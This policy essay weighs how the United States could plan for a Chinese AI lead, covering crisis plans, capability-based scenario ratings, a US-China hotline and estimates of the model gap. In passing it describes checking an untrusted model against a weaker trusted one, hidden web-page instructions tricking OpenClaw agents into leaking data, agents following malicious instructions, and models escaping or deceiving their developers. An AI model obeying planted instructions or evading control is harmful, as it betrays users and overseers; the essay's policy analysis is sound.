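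The essay recommends judging models on qualities such as transparency, running costs and ease of modification as well as raw ability. American models could then still attract customers if they no longer had the best scores. It also recommends making it easy to switch models, through international standards for how software connects to a model and a layer of software between a company's applications and the model. A company could then move to a Chinese model, or back to an American one, without rebuilding its applications.

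For risky uses, companies would check a powerful Chinese model against a weaker one they trust. If a hospital's Chinese model suggested a diagnosis, software would compare it with the trusted model's answer and warn the doctor if something looked wrong. This costs money and slows responses, so the essay proposes starting with uses such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control. But a hospital would choose the Chinese model because it was better, so the weaker model would sometimes trigger false warnings when the Chinese model was right.

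The most contentious proposal is to share some American data with Chinese developers. If a Chinese tool diagnosed illnesses far more accurately than its American counterpart, Foreign Affairs recommends that American hospitals use it even if doing so risked sharing patients' information, using anonymisation and similar techniques to limit the harm.

These preparations are mainly for losing a market. They would help companies cope with skewed answers, leaked data or a sudden loss of service, but not with a Chinese model that had escaped its developer's control.

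*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) comes closer to a crisis plan. Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the think tank Center for a New American Security, wants officials to ask what Chinese models can do, not just how far behind they are. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better at it. Remler argues that policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

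Remler recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026, the department had published only three, after delays of weeks or months. Remler also recommends classified testing by the Department of Energy and monthly meetings with allies about Chinese AI. These measures would be useful whether the Chinese model ranked first or fourth. But the 72-hour assessments would cover only released models, and a Chinese company or state project might take the lead with an unreleased one.

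### A contingency without a response

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is one of the few plans that explicitly mention a Chinese lead. It proposes an American project with a separate division to track Chinese progress and prepare for crises. The division's plans would be as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. One of the five scenarios is "compelling evidence that China has achieved, or is about to achieve, AGI" first.

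Under the paper's plan, analysts would gather that evidence by using electricity grid data to estimate how much power Chinese data centres were consuming, tracking chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. The analysts would work apart from the people building the American AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

The paper mainly warns here against false alarms about a rival's capabilities. It attributes much of the Manhattan Project's risk-taking to mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. It also describes the panic in January 2025 over DeepSeek's R1 model. Later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends.

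The paper offers no guidance on what to do if the alarm is real. Its entry on Chinese AGI is one sentence telling the division to prepare. Its entry on an American pause is much more detailed. It recommends that the United States tell China about the pause, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and start working towards a non-proliferation treaty.

A usable plan would have to state how much evidence of a Chinese lead is enough, and whether the American project should then speed up, carry on or stop. The paper recommends that leaders remain willing to abandon the race, but it doesn't say whether the project's board should accept more risk once China is ahead, when the pressure to do so would be greatest.

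One way to fill the gap would be to reverse the entry on an American pause. The United States could decide now what it would ask China to disclose, what evidence it would accept and what it would offer in return, such as its own safety research or a matching halt in American training. China's ability to deliver its side would depend partly on its own preparations.

### What China has in place

Chinese leaders have begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the Politburo (the Communist Party's top 24 officials) held a study session in February 2025 that placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety. A revised National Emergency Response Plan also addressed AI safety.

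In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, followed with more detailed guidance on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. But AI Safety in China points out that the guidance doesn't explicitly address the risks of frontier models.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes that developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and decide what they will do if a model crosses one. Regular testing would provide early warning. When a model crossed a threshold, its developer would filter its answers more strictly, restrict access to it or suspend it.

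China's broadest statement on AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents. The preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance because the speed and direction of that improvement could escape human control.

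The framework isn't law, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, said in an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment thought the previous version might preview technical standards, and possibly regulations.

China's binding rules give officials considerable power over ordinary products. According to Remler, developers must register public-facing AI products with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before deployment. The authorities can also access training data and model parameters. In a crisis, officials would therefore already know the main companies. But a register of public products could miss a model that a company was still training or using only in-house.

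Chinese agencies had some practice in March 2026, when millions of people in China started using OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew over a million views as a topic on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China. The agencies showed they could reach the public quickly, but warning users about a known product is much easier than stopping a model that its developer no longer controls.

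It is also unclear who would be in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has one institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military share responsibility. An American official with an urgent question might reach a diplomat who has never spoken to the engineers.

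### Companies and test results

Chinese companies have made safety promises but have a mixed record of keeping them. Seventeen signed voluntary commitments coordinated by an industry alliance, according to China Daily. At the 2024 Seoul summit, some Chinese and Western developers promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done so, though it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, did publish a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results.

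The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is evidence that a Chinese developer will sometimes hold back a model, at least for a while. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have been tuning their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks while some American companies slow their releases. Z.ai says this tuning benefits defenders and that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

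Outside tests give more reason for concern. Remler reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. AI Safety in China reports that a state-linked Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, concluded in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. AI Safety in China reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold by August.

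Most of these results concern people misusing a model or tricking it. They provide less evidence about whether a Chinese developer would notice a model deceiving it, which would matter more in the kind of crisis Plan C is meant to prevent.

### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist quoted in Transformer, has called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Others think a misaligned superintelligence would be just as deadly whichever country built it. How much it matters which country leads may differ for misalignment, war and concentrated power.

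People who expect more danger from misalignment under a Chinese lead cite Chinese companies' current practices. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that these companies generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority, and that regulators still focused mostly on political content and information security. A Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, since China would have only recently overtaken the United States, and neither country would feel able to slow down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that this kind of rivalry already leads companies to cut corners.

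On the other side, the Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has a strong reason to fear an AI it can't control. It can also stop a company without waiting for a new law. President Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in a speech on AI in July 2026, though experts in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure whether he meant misalignment as safety researchers understand it. Chinese policymakers have also focused more on getting AI widely used than on reaching AGI, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so they may feel less need to hurry. That would be less reassuring if China had taken the lead by shifting its focus to AGI.

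The risk from a Chinese lead depends heavily on whether warnings would reach senior leaders. An engineer in China who found a dangerous model would probably have to report it privately to officials, because going public could bring punishment. Those officials might bury the report if they wanted to please their superiors. An American engineer has a better chance of alerting the public, though the government might not act. On present evidence, a Chinese lead looks somewhat worse for misalignment risk, mainly because Chinese developers have done less to prepare. Their preparation could improve faster than the political system changes.

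People fear war partly because they think the leader in AI could disarm everyone else. James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a country planning to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan properly, and that the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. In his view, even a country with huge advantages from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the United States could remain independent even if China took the lead.

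Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. If the American government wrongly thought China was about to neutralise America's nuclear weapons, it might attack first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* tells the American project to expect such threats from its rivals, but if China led, the United States would be deciding whether to make them.

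Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on AI projects: protect them well enough that it would fail, threaten retaliation, or offer reassurance, for example by sharing information or technology. An American plan could specify in advance what reassurance from China would be enough. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the belief in a winner-takes-all race itself makes conflict more likely.

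The strongest reason to prefer an American lead is that a Chinese lead could give a few party leaders control of the most capable AI, with no election or independent court to take it from them. Remler notes that a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services, and that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party.

Sceptics answer that anyone who controlled a superintelligence could use it to stay in power, and that an American president might be tempted too. The centralised American project's list of emergencies includes an attempted coup by its own insiders. This weakens the case for an American lead but doesn't remove it, because China would start with fewer checks on power than the United States, even though the American ones might fail.

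### Does preparing for second place make it more likely?

Those who want the United States to stay first worry that preparing for a Chinese lead would divert effort from that goal. Williams (2025), then a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (not the Williams at the Center for Strategic and International Studies), wants the country to move faster and avoid regulation based on exaggerated risks of AI. On this view, a government that openly prepares to lose could discourage investors and allies, and could directly help China by making Chinese models easier to adopt.

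Simple arithmetic shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China takes the lead, and preparation would reduce the resulting harm by a tenth. Counting the unprepared harm as 100, the expected harm without preparation is

0.20 × 100 = 20.

With preparation, a Chinese lead would do 90 units of harm, so preparing would make things worse only if it raised the chance of such a lead above 22.2 percent (20 ÷ 90). If preparation reduced the harm by only 1 percent, the limit would be 20.2 percent, and even a slight distraction could do more harm than the preparation prevented.

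The limit depends on how much preparation would help. It doesn't depend on how bad a Chinese lead would be, because multiplying the harm by ten changes both sides equally. Someone who expects a narrow or temporary Chinese lead therefore has much more reason to prepare than someone who expects that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world permanently. The second person will think that almost no preparation would help, and so will put everything into staying first.

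The calculation leaves out any benefit of preparing if the United States stays ahead, which is often considerable.

| Preparation | Value if the United States stays ahead | Value if China leads | Cost to the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Chinese models quickly | Finds dangerous abilities in models anyone can download | Shows what to defend against | Some testers and computing time |
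| Tracking Chinese projects | Helps officials judge how long a pause could last | Gives earlier warning | Very little |
| Making it easy to change models | Keeps services running if an American model fails | Lets companies use the best model | Helps customers leave American developers |
| Checking one model against another | Catches errors in American models too | Makes Chinese models safer to use | Slower and more expensive services |
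| Sharing data with Chinese developers | Little | Better results for American users | Improves Chinese models |
| Writing a response to Chinese AGI | Reduces the risk of panic after a false alarm | Saves time when it matters most | Might look defeatist if it leaked |

The reply that preparation is useful whether or not China takes the lead is convincing for testing and intelligence, which a government trying to stay first would want anyway. It is weaker for making it easy to switch models. That would have helped allied companies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it could also lose American developers customers to cheaper Chinese rivals. The reply mostly fails for data sharing, because that could wait until a Chinese model was clearly better.

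Refusing to prepare is also risky, because a president with no plan for a Chinese lead has more reason to see one as a catastrophe, and might skip safety tests or threaten an attack to prevent it. A written plan for responding to Chinese AGI would address this risk, and the government could keep it secret, as it did with its nuclear war plans.

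## The case for plans that do not name a leader

Some planners would start with what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whoever trained the AI model involved, such as noticing an attack by an AI system or deciding within an hour which agency is in charge. If the government instead wrote separate plans for an American lead, a Chinese lead and a tie, it would have to work out during the crisis which one applied, and none of them might fit an open-weight model that strangers had modified.

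British pandemic planning shows the danger of preparing for the most likely threat. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the preparations hadn't allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted, so abilities that suit only one scenario are a poor investment.

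### Planning by capability

Their August 2026 paper takes a method that defence and disaster agencies already use for other dangers and adapts it to AI. A government collects varied scenarios, rates its possible actions against each one, and decides which actions to prepare.

The scenarios cover four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Each class has three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario for each one. For biological threats, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has permission to use the AI for that purpose, and whether few or many people have access to it. For example, an authorised team might cause an accident with a system that hardly anyone else has, or an unauthorised user might deliberately make a pathogen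 with a system that anyone can download.

The scenarios are meant to be varied rather than likely. The US government once used 15 national planning scenarios, and because 12 were about terrorism, its list of necessary abilities was skewed. Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. The researchers listed 65. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

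- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government do it in time without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. An effectiveness score of 3 means that the capability would change the course of the crisis. A side-effect score of 1 means that it requires only money and effort, and 3 means severe harm. Each scenario also has a severity score, from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

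A government can then apply whichever decision rule matches its priorities:

- No regret: the capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects.
- Decisive only: it scores 3 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects.
- Do no harm: it scores at least 2 for effectiveness and 1 for side effects.
- Load-bearing: it is necessary and scores at least 2 for effectiveness.
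- Worst case: it passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario with a severity of 3.

Suppose raters consider switching off a widely used model in a scenario that threatens human existence. They judge this applicable and necessary, and give it a 3 for effectiveness. They give it a 2 for side effects because hospitals and businesses would lose a service they rely on. Switching off the model passes every rule except "do no harm". A capability's rank under each rule depends on the share of scenarios in which it passes that rule. Every scenario counts equally, because weighting them by likelihood would require the predictions the method is meant to avoid.

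### The pilot

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. It did the rating itself instead of using a panel of experts and describes the numbers as illustrative. The library also fits a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

With those limits, two capabilities ranked near the top under most of the rules: institutional mobilisation (getting the right government bodies working on the problem) and joint action with other countries. If a full study found the same, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which working relationships already exist with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators.

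The ranking changed when only decisive capabilities counted. Institutional mobilisation passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32 percent, the most of any capability. This calls for caution about the main finding, because counting how often a capability helps tends to favour general ones such as coordination, which helps at least a little in almost any emergency.

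The pilot also suggests that governments need to do much of this before a crisis. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once. Of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, 62 percent included a need that a government could meet only by preparing in advance. The figure for cyber threats was 36 percent, because governments already have people and procedures for responding to cyberattacks. A prompt call from a company would achieve little if the agency receiving it had only half of what it needed to respond.

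### The missing question about location

None of the six questions used to generate scenarios across the four classes is about who developed the model or where it is. They cover how concentrated access is, whether the harm is tangible, whether AI has begun to improve itself, whether AI acts without human approval, whether anyone intends the outcome and whether the user has authorisation. The question about access comes closest, because it could distinguish an open-weight model from one that a company keeps to itself. But unreleased models at OpenAI and Alibaba would get the same answer.

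An American shutdown order would work on a model in California but not on one in Hangzhou. Raters have to consider whether an action can reach its target, so they should notice the problem if a scenario puts the model in Hangzhou. But the method doesn't ensure that any scenario does. If a scenario leaves the location open, a rater has to imagine one, and might well imagine California. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, leaving differences between countries to later audits. Mengesha and colleagues mention one such difference, that cutting off compute is easier for the country where it is located.

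The method therefore avoids assuming a leader, but a government can't use it to identify which of its abilities depend on one. A seventh question, on whether the model is within the government's legal reach, would fix this. But if every class included it, the full set of scenarios would double from 32 to 64, and one complete set of ratings would grow from 2,080 judgments to 4,160. Asking the question only about capabilities that require legal power or a developer's help would add fewer judgments.

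One scenario in the power-concentration class, "Winning the AGI Race", concerns who gets ahead, and none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable in it. The researchers think this could mean their list has a gap, or that a race isn't the kind of sudden emergency the method was designed for. The other 52 capabilities might also change the result.

A method that names no leader is particularly useful to countries that don't expect to lead. Britain can't base a crisis plan on issuing orders to a British company at the frontier, and it can't be sure of access to American models. Because the scenarios contain no secret intelligence, allies could also share them and find out which ally has which abilities.

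### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three broader questions in Foreign Affairs. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using and imitating what already exists? Each question has two possible answers, which combine into eight possible worlds.

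Some policies look good in one possible world and bad in another. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip export controls as far as the government could enforce them. If copying is easy and China has developed its own alternative to American chips, the same controls would be almost useless. In a world without superintelligence where copying is easy, they might hurt the United States by making it harder to spread American technology abroad. Secrecy would be vital in the first of these worlds but would achieve little in the last.

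Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing the most likely world as a base case and testing each policy against it. They say officials should then look for ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even those they consider unlikely, and prefer policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse. Each world would have a "ready-to-execute plan", and intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the country was moving from one world to another.

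Their scheme is less neutral than Mengesha and colleagues' method, because its stated goal is to secure an American advantage. It is also about countries, so it offers little help to someone wondering whether OpenAI or Anthropic will be in front. They say that if China led, Washington would need to be ready to "manage and mitigate the harms", but they don't say how. Still, the scheme makes planners state their assumptions. Someone who wants to use a long American lead to work on safety is assuming that rivals can't copy quickly. If rivals can, most of that lead could be lost.

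### Preparing for the worst

Another approach is to prepare for whatever would do the most damage. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), published by *Foreign Affairs* and the research institute RAND, describes how events overturned the plans of three American presidents. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's hopes of reducing the country's foreign commitments. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruined Joe Biden's attempt to keep relations with Moscow stable. In each case, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest problems those trends might cause.

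Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to be ready to change course whether or not they expect much from AI. Officials can do this without predicting which company or country will lead, but they must choose a worst case to prepare for, and that choice can assume a leader. One official may picture a Chinese superintelligence that disarms the United States, and another an American model that nobody controls. Preparing only for the first would be as narrow as preparing only for the most likely future.

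In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, the few capabilities that only the existential scenarios required all involved containing compute, models, deployments or infrastructure. Containment depends heavily on where the model is and who controls the machines, so a government preparing for those scenarios soon has to consider who is ahead.

### Plans that survive a false assumption

A long plan can fail even if each of its assumptions is probably true. If a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them do is

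0.9^8 ≈ 43 percent.

A broader plan would include several measures that rest on different assumptions, so that one false assumption wouldn't ruin all of them. Google DeepMind's safety plan from April 2025 does this to some extent. The company would try to train its models not to pursue harmful goals, and would also limit the damage they could do if the training failed. But both measures protect only against Google DeepMind's own models.

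Several measures can look independent while sharing a leader assumption. Suppose a government has three ways to stop a dangerous model, each with an independent 50 percent chance of working, but all three work only on American models. If there is a 70 percent chance that the model is American, the plan's chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 61 percent.

A fourth measure of the same kind would raise this to only 66 percent. One that was equally likely to work, but could work wherever the model came from, would raise it to 81 percent, mostly because it could help in the 30 percent of cases where the original three could do nothing.

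It is hard to find a measure that would stop a foreign model as reliably as an order stops an American one, so a real plan would gain less than the calculation suggests. But the calculation shows why a planner should ask what each new measure has in common with the existing ones. In 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher examined four possible futures for AI and the conditions for a good outcome in each. They favoured building the ability to switch off and halt dangerous AI development.

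### Eight measures in four cases

The table compares eight measures that the US government might prepare. In the first three cases the crisis starts with the leading model, and in the fourth it starts with an open-weight model, whether or not that model is the most capable. The ratings come from the author's reasoning, not from the pilot or any other study.

| Measure | Expected US company leads | Another US company leads | Closed Chinese model leads | Open-weight model causes the crisis |
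|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the expected leader's chief executive | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Shutdown order | High | High | Low | Low |
| Cutting off compute | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Detecting attacks by AI | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Rapid software repair | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Alignment methods published in advance | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| US-China incident hotline | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
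| Lead agency chosen in advance | High | High | High | High |

The call is valuable in the first case because the chief executive can explain what happened and stop the model at once. In the other cases, the person on the phone can offer advice but doesn't control the dangerous model.

A shutdown order works equally well on either American company, but not on a Chinese one. The order could make American websites stop offering an open-weight model for download, but people who already had the model could keep running it.

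Cutting off compute has the same strengths at home. It gets a low rating for a closed Chinese model because the developer could still run its most important model in China, even if it lost any chips it rented abroad. It does somewhat better against an open-weight model because large cloud companies could refuse to run it. That would limit how many copies could work at once, but someone could still use the model on a private machine.

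Detection and software repair become more important as the first three measures become less useful. If the model is American, the developer can supply logs and switch it off, so the government needs less outside evidence and has less damage to repair. If the model is Chinese, signs of an attack on American networks may be the first warning. Copies of an open-weight model could keep attacking for months, so fixing the flaws they exploit may be the only lasting remedy. Neither measure would help much in a crisis that didn't involve computer attacks, such as a pathogen already spreading.

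Published alignment methods are the only measure in the table rated higher if another American company leads than if the expected one does. The expected leader probably wrote the methods or already knows them, so publishing them adds little if it leads. Another American company or a Chinese one could use them to make its model safer, but only if they suited its systems and it chose to adopt them, so both of those cases are rated medium. The methods can't repair copies of an open-weight model that are already in use.

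The hotline has some value even if the model is American, because Washington could tell Beijing that an accident wasn't an attack. Lawfare argues more broadly for such a line as one layer of defence for when prevention fails. If the leading model is Chinese and closed, the hotline could provide the first warning and the quickest way to ask for a halt. The high rating assumes that Beijing would use it. In the fourth case, the two governments could exchange technical details about how to detect and block the model, but neither could withdraw it.

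A hotline between two countries also rests on an assumption about who leads. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a bilateral channel partly because the United States and China lead in frontier AI. The channel would work equally well whichever of the two is ahead, but it would not cover a third country. The paper proposes a voluntary channel limited to technical information, with regular exchanges between emergencies to keep it working. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' consultations about military safety at sea. Such meetings could also settle which incidents call for a warning, since neither government has yet made that clear.

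Choosing a lead agency in advance has no effect on the model by itself, but it gets a high rating throughout because somebody has to decide which of the other seven measures to use.

### Thin where it matters most

The measures that hold up best in the table mostly help a government notice a crisis, organise itself and limit the damage. The measures that can stop the model at its source (the call, the order and the cut to compute) depend on who built it and where it is. A fair objection is that a neutral plan is weakest where a government has the most power to prevent a catastrophe. The pilot gives this objection some support, since containment was decisive more often than anything else and general coordination rarely was.

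An arrangement can also be neutral because it requires very little. Trump and Xi's November agreement on human involvement in major military operations applies equally to both countries, whichever is ahead, but neither has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Whether to prefer a general measure depends partly on how confident the planner is about the leader. Suppose a government can afford only one of two preparations. The first would prevent 60 percent of the harm if the guess about the leader was right, and none if it was wrong. The second would prevent 30 percent whoever was ahead. If p is the chance that the guess is right, the first is better when

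p × 60 > 30, or p > 50 percent.

A planner could be 80 percent sure that the leader will be American but only 35 percent sure that it will be Anthropic. Preparing an order that applies to every American developer would then be a better use of the money than the general measure, while building a close relationship with Anthropic alone would be a worse one.

Governments don't usually have to choose between a general plan and one that names a leader. A crisis plan could have a general core, covering detection, repair and who is in charge, with a short annex for each plausible leader. The annex for an American company would list the people to call, the legal powers available and the data centres where its models run. The annex for a Chinese company would set out what Washington would ask Beijing to do, through which channel, and what it would offer in return. The annex for an open-weight model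 would cover the main download sites and cloud companies, and how to send software fixes to the organisations most at risk.

Annexes need upkeep because staff change jobs and companies move their models. The American planning scenarios that focused on terrorism still shaped the government's list of capabilities long after the main threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that officials revisit their scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear, and a change of leader could be one of those signs.

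Officials might also spend nearly all their time on the annex for the company they expect to lead, which would bring back the assumption the plan was supposed to avoid. Rehearsals could reduce this risk if the organisers chose the developer at random and told the players which one it was only after the exercise had begun.

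## How large is the American lead, and how well can it be predicted?

A plan that names a leader depends on predicting the leader correctly. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of any public model. Most estimates put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. Since 2023, it has been safe to predict that an American company would lead, but not which one. In 2024, well-informed people badly underestimated how soon a Chinese developer would get close.

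### Counting days

The simplest measure is the number of days by which an open-weight model trails a proprietary one (one that customers can use but not download). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a public proprietary model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from a Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate. This method, from exam marking, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so models given different tests can be compared on one scale.

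| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The two American models in the table are far apart, at 71 and 175 days. Amazon Ergo, released on December 1, is the best American open-weight model and is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

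These figures are for release days, when the lag is at its smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and Raschka measured the lag again on December 3:

November 4 − September 1 = 64 days

December 3 − September 1 = 93 days

Kimi stayed the same during those 29 days, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. If nobody does so before January 1, the lag will be 122 days by then. If open-weight models always arrived 64 days behind and 120 days apart, headlines at each launch would report a two-month gap, but the average lag would be 64 + 60 = 124 days, or about four months.

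The measured lead also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service about two weeks before it published the weights, so Chinese developers had reached that level roughly 50 days after Anthropic. The service date is better for comparing the two countries, unless the concern is copies that nobody can recall, which calls for the date the weights were published.

### Four months, seven months, eight months

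The research organisation Epoch AI avoids the release-day problem by measuring the lag every day and averaging the results. It estimates that the best open-weight model was four months behind the best closed one from January to late May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the two are plausibly equal, given the uncertainty in their scores. If it required the open model to have the higher score, the 2026 lag would be six months.

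In a separate comparison of countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This average is longer than the open-weight lag partly because some of the best open models in the earlier years, such as Llama 3.1, were American. A figure for open models, particularly one that covers those years, is therefore a poor measure of how far China is behind.

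Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the gap differently, using METR's data on task horizons. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can usually complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In its September report, Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

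CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, gives the longest of the recent estimates of the lag. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier when the model came out in April. The lag also varies by subject, and Barry puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

### What 3 percent means

The gap sounds much smaller when expressed as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. Mozilla also put the gap at 3 percent in July,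 two months before it estimated the gap at 4.4 months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. That figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* lists the scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

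On a scale of this kind, only the difference between two scores means anything. A difference of 39 points implies that the American model would win a share of votes equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 percent.

If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the 2.7 percent gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, but voters would still prefer the American model 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow win, though people voting on everyday answers may not notice a difference that would matter in a long research project or a cyberattack.

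### Harder tests, wider gaps

Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, also publishes an Intelligence Index, which averages the results of many tests. The firm replaces tests as models approach full marks. The Decoder reported that when the firm introduced version 4 in January, the top score was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version.

Each change also affects the gap. The table compares the same pairs of models on earlier and later versions. The first pair's earlier scores, from April, are in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and its later scores are from the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June. The second pair's earlier scores are from NeuronFeed, and its later scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*.

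| Models | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 and 52 (13 percent gap) | 55 and 44 (20 percent gap) |
| Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | 61 and 57 (7 percent gap) | 51 and 44 (14 percent gap) |

The biggest change came on October 27, with version 5 of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had just entered the previous version in fourth place, 3 points behind the leader. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow* (Pearl, 2026) reports that it was ninth on version 5, 12 points behind. Private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the index. In September the share was 45 percent, according to The Code.

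The obvious explanation is that Chinese developers had trained their models for the public tests. Sridhar Ramaswamy, head of the software company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or the tests had leaked. Even Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, thought the old ranking had overrated them, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026).

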